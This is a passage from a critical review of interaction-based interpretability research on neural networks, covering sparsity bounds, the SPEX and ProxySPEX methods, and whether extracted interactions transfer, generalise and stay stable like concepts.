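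Ren, Gao and colleagues removed such noise before counting the interactions. They allowed each output to change by up to 4 percent of the difference between the output with all the words shown and the output with none, and chose the changes that minimized the interactions' total absolute effect. This is reasonable if the small irregularities don't matter. But a trained network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same masked input, so this "noise" is part of the network's behaviour that the researchers have decided not to explain.

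They also list periodic functions, such as the sine of a sum of inputs, and OR relationships among many variables. If any of ten blue patches is enough for a network to recognise the sky, describing this takes 1,023 AND effects but only one OR effect.

### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues later replaced the three conditions with two criteria and included OR interactions. The average output v̄_i with i variables shown has to rise with each additional variable. It also has to rise smoothly, so that

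|v̄_{i+2} − 2v̄_{i+1} + v̄_i| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. The left side is the difference between the gains from two successive variables. They scale the outputs to run from 0 to at most about 1. If we halve the scores of "take it easy" to fit this scale, the average gains from the three successive words are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.83. The largest difference is 0.75, so C must be at least 2.25.

Their bound on the number of salient interactions is

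U = Q / (ηε).

Here ε is both the largest permitted mismatch with the network's outputs and the threshold for a salient effect. To find Q, we sum the AND effects and the OR effects separately for each order, then find the smallest total of the absolute values of these sums that the average outputs allow. As before, η measures how much of the effects' strength remains after positive and negative effects cancel. For U to be an upper bound, we must compute η from the same sums as Q, because larger sums would allow more interactions.

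This bound rules out a dense explanation, but it is well above the number of effects observed in the experiments. Suppose the full output is 1 and ε is 0.02, which corresponds to the experiments' tolerance. The effects must then add up to at least 0.98, so Q is at least 0.98. With the average η of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, U is at least 130 and 198, respectively, compared with about 2,048 possible AND and OR effects for ten variables.

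The criteria don't guarantee a small Q for every network. The result is partly a proof and partly a simulation. For each choice of n, C and ε, Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 sequences of average outputs that meet both criteria and reported the value that Q stayed below in 95 percent of them. In the other 5 percent, which also meet the criteria, Q reached or exceeded that value. A real network's averages may also be quite unlike a randomly drawn sequence, so its Q could be higher or lower than the simulation suggests.

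The observed counts cover more networks than the earlier study, including four image classifiers, a network for three-dimensional shapes, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 and did not clearly rise or fall with model size. When the researchers kept only the 100 strongest interactions and corrected for the average error, they reproduced the outputs for all masked inputs with an R² of 0.997.

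This is strong evidence that a short list can describe how these outputs depend on the chosen variables. But the method is designed to find short lists. It minimises the total absolute effect while matching 1,024 outputs, and such a problem always has a best solution with at most 1,024 non-zero effects. About half of the 2,048 effects could therefore be 0 even if the outputs were random, so the informative result is the further drop from 1,024 to fewer than 80. The researchers also calculated the 0.997 on the same masked inputs they used to fit the effects, so it doesn't measure how well the list predicts outputs for new masked inputs.

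### Ten words out of a long text

These experiments use about ten variables because each added variable doubles the number of masked inputs to run. At 1,000 masked inputs per second, ten variables take about a second, 30 take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is far from computationally efficient.

A result for ten words is weak evidence about a passage of 400, because the other 390 words stay unmasked. Ren, Gao and colleagues excluded words on a standard list of common words to ignore. That list includes "it" and "not", so their experiment could not have found an interaction for "take it easy" or for a negation with "not". Their bound describes how the number of interactions grows with n, but the language model experiments keep n at ten, so they do not test this growth.

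Larger variables can cover a whole input. To test their criteria on images, Zhang and colleagues merged 25 blocks into 13 variables, which require 8,192 masked inputs per image. Ren, Gao and colleagues enlarged the regions in pictures of digits from 3 by 3 pixels to 5 by 5 and 7 by 7, and the interactions remained about as sparse. But larger variables hide any interactions inside them, so sparsity among 13 variables does not imply sparsity among thousands of pixels.

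### Searching without listing every set

A group at the University of California, Berkeley has tested sparsity on much longer inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, find interactions among up to about 1,000 variables without examining every set. They use the Fourier transform of the masked outputs:

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S∩T|} F(T).

Each coefficient F(T) belongs to a set of variables T. It contributes positively if we show an even number of the variables in T and negatively if we show an odd number. We can calculate the AND effects from these coefficients with

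I(T) = (−2)^{|T|} Σ_{S⊇T} F(S).

The two descriptions contain the same information, but a function that is sparse in one may not be sparse in the other:

| Function of three words | Non-zero AND effects, counting the empty set | Non-zero Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| "Take it easy" | 3 | 8 |
| Parity | 8 | 1 |

So whether a network encodes few interactions depends on the kind of interaction we choose, just as the sparsest description of the wheel and window photographs depended on how we measured sparsity.

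Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier transform because it does not amplify noise. An earlier algorithm that searched for AND effects directly failed in practice because it amplified noise. Converting the Fourier results into AND effects brings back some of the problem, because the conversion formula multiplies an error in the coefficient of a five-word set by 32.

SPEX chooses the masked inputs so that it can compute sums of coefficients from relatively few outputs. If only a few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. To identify that coefficient's set of words, SPEX recomputes the sum after switching some words between masked and unmasked. This reverses the coefficient's sign in the sum if the set contains an odd number of the switched words. The pattern of signs over many switches identifies the set, and an error-correcting code allows for some wrong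 signs. SPEX then removes the coefficients it has found and looks for more.

With 100 variables and interactions among up to five of them, this takes about 20,000 masked inputs, although there are 75 million sets of five variables and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to mask the input. Kang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and two collections of reading comprehension questions. For long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20 percent better than methods that give each word or sentence a single score. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary to answer the question.

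SPEX's developers measured how well it matched the network's outputs on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each input that they had not used to find the coefficients. This is a stricter test than fitting and checking interactions on the same 1,024 outputs. The developers acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the coefficients are not sparse, so its success on unseen masked inputs is evidence that the coefficients are also sparse for inputs with more than ten variables.

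### Fewer masked inputs with trees

Running a large language model 20,000 times to explain one answer takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by training a surrogate. It masks random parts of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits many small decision trees whose predictions it sums. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest.

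The trees work well because the large coefficients tend to form a hierarchy. If a set of words has a large coefficient, the sets that leave out one of its words usually do too. Butler and colleagues examined 20 inputs from each of two tasks and found that, on average, over 80 percent of these smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

The smaller sets in this hierarchy need not have AND effects of their own. In "take it easy", no pair of words has an AND effect, but all eight Fourier coefficients are non-zero, so the hierarchy is perfect. A network with a few strong AND interactions would therefore produce this hierarchy. The observation fits the claims of Zhang's group, although other kinds of function could also explain it.

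On four datasets, with inputs of 60 to 512 variables, ProxySPEX matched the models' outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than a sparse linear model with one score per variable. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of masked inputs grew, but the linear model stopped. Removing the words ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20 percent more. For film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients matched the outputs as well as all the coefficients from the trees. The method may do worse when the interactions are not hierarchical. For instance, if the output depended only on the parity of five words, no smaller set of those words would help the trees find the interaction.

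Butler and colleagues also used attention heads as the variables, switching off heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of masking words and measuring the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They tested groups of three layers and found that interactions between heads in the same layer mattered much more in late layers than in early ones. The experiment extends the method to the network's internal parts, though it doesn't identify what any head represents.

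The good match on long texts applies mainly to heavily masked versions of them. If each of 400 words has a 50% chance of being masked, nearly all the test inputs keep between 170 and 230 words. A list of coefficients could predict the network's outputs on these inputs well and still be wrong about the effect of removing two words from the complete review. This is less of a problem in ten-word experiments, because they include every masked input, from the empty one to the original.

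## Whether interactions behave like concepts

A concept should apply to more than one case. A short list of interactions may reproduce a network's outputs for every masked version of one input and still share nothing with the list for the next input, in which case we would hardly call its entries concepts. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, ask whether a network has learned its interactions or whether they are only a mathematical way of rewriting its outputs. Because universal matching holds for every function, it can't answer this question, so they test properties that the formula doesn't guarantee. These are sparsity, whether the same interactions appear in different inputs and in different networks, and whether each one consistently shifts the output in the same direction.

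Their networks classified finished tic-tac-toe games, indoor locations (from wifi signal strength), handwritten digits, faces with and without eyeglasses, birds, and three-dimensional objects represented as point clouds.

### The same interactions in different inputs

We can say that two inputs share an interaction only if we know which of their variables correspond. This is easy for tic-tac-toe, where each square of the board is a variable. For faces, people marked the same nine parts in every photograph: the forehead, each eye, the nose, each cheek, the mouth, the chin and the hair.

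Li and Zhang count how often each interaction is salient in the inputs of one class and put the k most frequent ones in a dictionary D_k. (This dictionary is a list of interactions, not of vectors as in a sparse autoencoder.) Its coverage is

ρ(k) = E_x[|D_k ∩ Ω_x| / |Ω_x|],

where Ω_x is the set of salient interactions for the input x and E_x is the average over inputs. Suppose three faces have these salient interactions:

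| Face | Salient interactions | Share covered by the two most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "eyes", "eyes and nose", "hair" | 2/3 |
| 2 | "eyes", "eyes and nose" | 2/2 |
| 3 | "eyes", "mouth and chin" | 1/2 |

The two most frequent interactions are "eyes" and "eyes and nose", and their coverage is (0.67 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.72.

The experiments first counted an interaction as salient if its effect exceeded 10 percent of the strongest one. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions then usually covered more than 60 to 80 percent of the salient interactions. With a threshold of 5 percent, the dictionaries needed 40 to 150 entries. In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues in 2026, a dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0 percent of the salient interactions for 50 faces from the CelebA collection and 68.7 percent for 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects. People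 had divided the motorbikes into nine parts as well.

Nine parts form 511 non-empty sets, each with a possible AND and OR effect, so 100 effects chosen at random would cover about 10 percent, much less than the dictionaries do. However, the researchers seem to have built each dictionary from the same inputs they tested it on, so coverage of new faces may be lower. Faces also look alike, and the annotation aligns their parts, so even an untrained network might respond similarly when we mask different faces. Measuring coverage for an untrained network would show how much of the 83 percent comes from learning.

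### The same interactions in different networks

Let Ω₁ and Ω₂ be the sets of salient interactions that two networks have for the same input. The overlap, |Ω₁ ∩ Ω₂| / |Ω₁|, is the fraction of the first network's salient interactions that the second network also has. Li and Zhang compared networks with different starting weights and networks with different designs, and found overlaps of 0.5 to 0.95. Random sets of the same size usually had an overlap below 0.05.

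Much of the wide range comes from the threshold. They always used 5 percent for the second network but raised the first network's threshold from 5 to 30 percent, so that only its strongest interactions needed a match. For pairs of networks that recognise the digit 3, the overlaps were:

| Threshold for the first network | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two VGG-13 networks | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
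| Two VGG-16 networks | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

With equal thresholds, about four in ten salient interactions have no match, even though the measure allows matching effects to have opposite signs. The overlap is still greater than the 42 percent of units that Paulo and Belrose's two sparse autoencoders shared, although the criteria for a match are quite different.

The comparison with random sets is too easy to beat because it draws from all possible sets, while real interactions may be mostly small. Ten variables form only 55 sets of one or two variables. If two networks each had 40 salient interactions, all of one or two variables, they would share about 73 percent of them by chance. A fairer control would draw random sets of the same sizes as the real interactions.

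Lou and colleagues compared language models and did require the same sign. Both models received the same prompt, with ten of its meaningful words as variables, and the researchers explained the score of a token that both models ranked highly. Depending on the models, there were 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 unshared ones. Yet among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, the shared interactions accounted for 61 to 77 percent of the score, as measured by

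κ = |sum of shared effects| / (|sum of shared effects| + |sum of unshared effects|).

A few interactions can account for most of the score because positive and negative effects cancel within each sum. For example, if the shared effects are 2 and 1 and the unshared ones are 5 and −4, the sums are 3 and 1, so κ is 0.75. But the shared effects make up only 3 of the 12 units of total strength, or 25 percent.

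Lou and colleagues compare the unshared interactions to noise. However, effects that cancel for the complete prompt may not cancel when a word is masked. If we mask a word that belongs only to the set with the effect of −4, the score rises by 4. An explanation that omits both effects would not predict this rise.

The extraction method may also affect these figures. Lou and colleagues follow a method by Chen, Lou and colleagues, which can divide the outputs between AND and OR to favour interactions that several networks share. If they used this option, it produced part of the overlap. Otherwise, some of the disagreement may come from the extraction itself, because repeated extractions from one network can differ. Extracting interactions twice from each model would help show how much.

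Models from different families also share interactions, so Lou and colleagues doubt that a common architecture or origin can fully explain the sharing. But language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and they may share an interaction because it is common in that text, just as several image networks may all rely on snow to recognise wolves.

### Consistent signs and readable phrases

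Suppose an interaction is salient with a positive effect in m₊ inputs of a class and with a negative effect in m₋. Li and Zhang measure its consistency by

β = max(m₊, m₋) / (m₊ + m₋).

An interaction that raises the score for 40 motorbikes and lowers it for 10 has a β of 0.8. The average β, weighted by how often each interaction occurs, was usually above 0.8. In five published examples, "light, front wheel, mid frame" always raised the score for "motorbike", while "handle, front wheel, front frame" usually lowered it.

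This measure cannot fall below 0.5. If a coin toss decided each sign, the average would be 0.75 for an interaction that occurs in two inputs and 0.62 for one that occurs in ten. An average of 0.8 therefore indicates somewhat more consistency than chance, but one occurrence in five still has the less common sign. Li and Zhang call β "discrimination power", but all the inputs come from one class, so β doesn't show whether an interaction distinguishes that class from others. "Light, front wheel, mid frame" might raise the "motorbike" score of a bicycle just as much.

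Some of the interactions are easier to understand than others. For the sentence "It's just not very smart", a network that scores how positive a text is had these effects, among others:

| Interaction | Effect |
|---|---|
| not, very | −2.56 |
| just, not | −1.52 |
| just, very | 0.95 |
| just, very, smart | 0.84 |
| not, smart | −0.77 |

A person would probably choose "not smart" as the phrase that makes the sentence negative, but it has the weakest effect in the table. When the language model OPT-1.3B completed a sentence about diabetes, "body, stores" and "affects, and, stores" were among the strongest interactions. Li and Zhang consider both meaningful, but most people would not recognise the second as a concept.

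### Wrong labels, noisy inputs and a colour shortcut

Li and Zhang also looked for cases where networks do not learn such concepts. In one test, they gave random labels to a growing share of the wifi training data, so the network had to memorise examples with no common pattern. In another, they kept the labels but replaced each input x with (1 − δ)x + δε, where ε is random noise and δ sets its strength. In both cases, dictionaries covered fewer of the salient interactions, and the signs became less consistent.

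This is some of their best evidence. Only the training data changed, not the formula or the variables, so coverage and consistency must depend partly on what the network has learned. However, the experiments used one small dataset and one kind of network.

The third case is harder to interpret. Li and Zhang changed a collection of bird pictures so that every bird was blue and every background red. Networks trained on these pictures were 100 percent accurate, compared with about 96 percent for networks trained on the originals. Interactions among several parts accounted for only a small share of the total interaction strength. They conclude that the networks had collapsed into simple models that didn't need complex visual concepts.

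But "blue" is also a concept, and easier to name than most. It is missing from the list because each blue region can raise the score by itself. The list instead contains "head", "wing" and "tail", which show where the network found its evidence but not that the colour mattered. These single-part effects would probably recur from bird to bird with the same sign, so an engineer could not tell from high coverage and consistency that the network relied on a shortcut.

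### New data and the course of training

If interactions carry knowledge, those found in the training data should also appear in new data. Zhou and colleagues average each interaction's effect over the training inputs of a class and over its test inputs. They measure similarity by adding up the smaller of each interaction's two averages and dividing by the sum of the larger ones, treating positive and negative effects separately. If two interactions average 1.0 and 0.4 in training and 0.8 and 0.6 in testing, the similarity is (0.8 + 0.4)/(1.0 + 0.6) = 0.75. Interactions among few variables were more similar between training and test data than those among many.

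He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, propose a test that takes fewer resources. They train a second network on the test data and count an interaction as generalisable if it is salient in both networks with the same sign. Zhang and colleagues applied this test to an image network by training one copy on each half of a collection. More than 70 percent of the effects of single variables were generalisable, compared with 32.75 percent of the effects of sets of six. Across all set sizes, 42.7 percent of positive effects and 31.6 percent of negative effects were generalisable.

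More than half of the interaction strength was therefore specific to one of two networks with the same design, trained on similar pictures. The difference in pictures may not be the only cause, because two networks can also differ after training on the same data. Training two copies on the same half of the pictures would separate these causes.

Part of the decline with size may come from how the effects are defined, because noise in the outputs accumulates in the effects of larger sets. The number of variables in a concept is also a poor measure of how complicated people find it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a small ball and a large one, which are equally easy to recognise although the large one covers many more pixels.

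Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, tracked interactions during training. Networks with random weights had mainly medium-sized interactions, perhaps partly because ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. Early in training, medium and large interactions weakened and small ones strengthened. Later, the networks gradually learned larger interactions, starting at about the time the gap between training and test error began to widen.

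An untrained network can therefore have salient interactions, so a strong effect alone is not evidence of knowledge. But training changes the interactions in a way that fits what we know about overfitting, which suggests that the small interactions partly reflect what the network has learned. He et al. call non-generalisable interactions the direct cause of the gap between training and test error. This is closer to restating the gap, because the effects add up to the output, and a network whose outputs fail on new data must therefore have interactions that fail there too.

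### What a change of capital letters does

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* tests stability by keeping the model and the question the same but changing details of the surrounding prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, this changed the effect of "lay, eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched to a wrong answer.

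When such a change altered a model's answer, about half of the salient interactions changed sign. Only 2.7 to 6.8 percent kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their original strength. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

The researchers summarise the change from a to b as |a − b| divided by the average of |a| and |b|. This gives 0 for no change and 2 for a reversed sign. The averages for 50 language models ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. Even a score of 1.27 is equivalent to an effect becoming about 4.5 times as strong. Larger models and models with more consistent answers had lower scores, so the measure reflects the models' behaviour to some extent. Small interactions were again the most stable.

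The paper treats this instability as a weakness of the models. It may also be a weakness of the definition, since the extraction itself can produce different lists for the same network. Someone who wants to know which concepts led to an answer would get a very different list after a change in capitalization, even if the answer stayed the same.

### People label the parts

Interactions can depend on human labels, although their formula contains none and so seems more objective than a definition based on labelled concepts. In the tests with faces, birds and motorbikes, people labelled the parts that serve as input variables. The original motorbike labels distinguished six parts, and the researchers split the wheels and the frame to get nine. If they had kept "wheel" as one part, no interaction could have involved only the front wheel.

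The labels still leave more for the network to determine than a fixed list of concepts does, because nobody chooses which of the 511 sets have strong effects. But each resulting concept must be a combination of the labelled parts. For faces and birds, Li and Zhang averaged each effect over backgrounds that ranged from fully masked to unchanged, instead of treating the background as a variable. If a network recognised birds by the sky behind them, no interaction on the list could include the sky.

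They reply that labelled parts are not necessary. When they divided faces automatically into regions of similar pixels, the interactions were still sparse, and some resembled "two eyes" or "half face". They also describe these interactions as transferable, but support this with examples instead of a coverage figure. Computing that figure would require a person or an algorithm to match the regions of one face to those of another.

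### Inputs the network never saw

Li and Zhang mask a tic-tac-toe square by replacing it with its average over all games, where X counts as 1, O as −1 and an empty square as 0. This average is usually a fraction, which no real board contains. They mask a motorbike's wheel by moving its points to the centre of the point cloud, so the network receives a motorbike with a dense clump in the middle, unlike anything in its training data.

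Training never corrected the network's outputs for masked inputs, so an effect may reflect how the network reacts to odd shapes more than how it recognises motorbikes. This problem applies to almost every effect on the list, because the basic formula for an AND effect uses only the outputs for a set of variables and its subsets. The output for the original, unmasked input enters only the effect of all the variables together.

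Zhang's group can respond that networks in practice have to recognise partly hidden objects, and that learned baseline values reduce the distortion. This response is more convincing when one or two parts are missing than when eight of a motorbike's nine parts have collapsed into its centre. Replacing missing parts with realistic alternatives would make the inputs more natural, but someone would have to choose the alternatives.

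Researchers also choose the output score and the threshold above which an effect counts as salient. In the studies above, the threshold was 5 or 10 percent of the strongest effect, or 2 or 3 percent of the average difference between the outputs for original and fully masked inputs. In the study of prompt changes, the ranking of the 50 models hardly changed across 16 thresholds, with an average correlation of 0.99. As with Network Dissection, the threshold seems to affect comparisons between models less than it affects the list of concepts for any one model.

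### Whole networks and single neurons

Ren and colleagues write that a network with a non-zero AND effect must "equivalently encode" an AND relationship, although no neuron explicitly represents it. "Equivalently" here means that a logical model with this relationship produces the same outputs as the network. Yet they object to older surrogate models because matching outputs do not guarantee the same reasoning. They also cite Cynthia Rudin's warning that inaccurate explanations can do harm when the stakes are high, and work by Ghassemi and colleagues on failures of explanations in healthcare.

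Their answer is that interactions have four properties together: sparsity, universal matching, transfer between inputs and consistent signs. These properties make interactions more useful than an arbitrary surrogate. But all four describe only how outputs change under masking, so none of them can distinguish the two rules for wheels and windows in the section on distillation.

Zhang and colleagues argue that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because interactions transfer between inputs and models in a way that neurons do not. They report no experiment with neurons to support this. The comparison would also favour interactions, because two networks that receive the same prompt have the same input variables, which show which interactions correspond, while researchers must first work out which neurons correspond. A fairer test could match neurons by their responses to the same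 masked inputs and then measure the overlap.

The missing location also matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues hope people will eventually inspect and adjust networks at the level of interactions, but an engineer who finds a harmful interaction does not learn from it which weights to change.

Li and Zhang acknowledge that they have no proof that transferable concepts emerge, that such a proof may not exist, and that it is "still hard to say" whether interactions are an essential explanation of a network. The open problems they list include distinguishing memorisation from reasoning and judging whether a network's detailed logic is correct. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe interactions as an analytical tool that is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

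The experiments on transfer, consistent signs and generalisation described here come from Zhang's group. The study of prompt changes comes from Tongji University, but its corresponding author, Wen Shen, appears to have co-authored the paper by Zhou and colleagues too. Berkeley's work on SPEX and ProxySPEX gives more independent support for sparsity, but it uses a different kind of interaction and does not repeat the transfer tests. Li and Zhang have published their code, so other groups can repeat those tests, preferably with untrained networks and random sets of matching sizes as controls.
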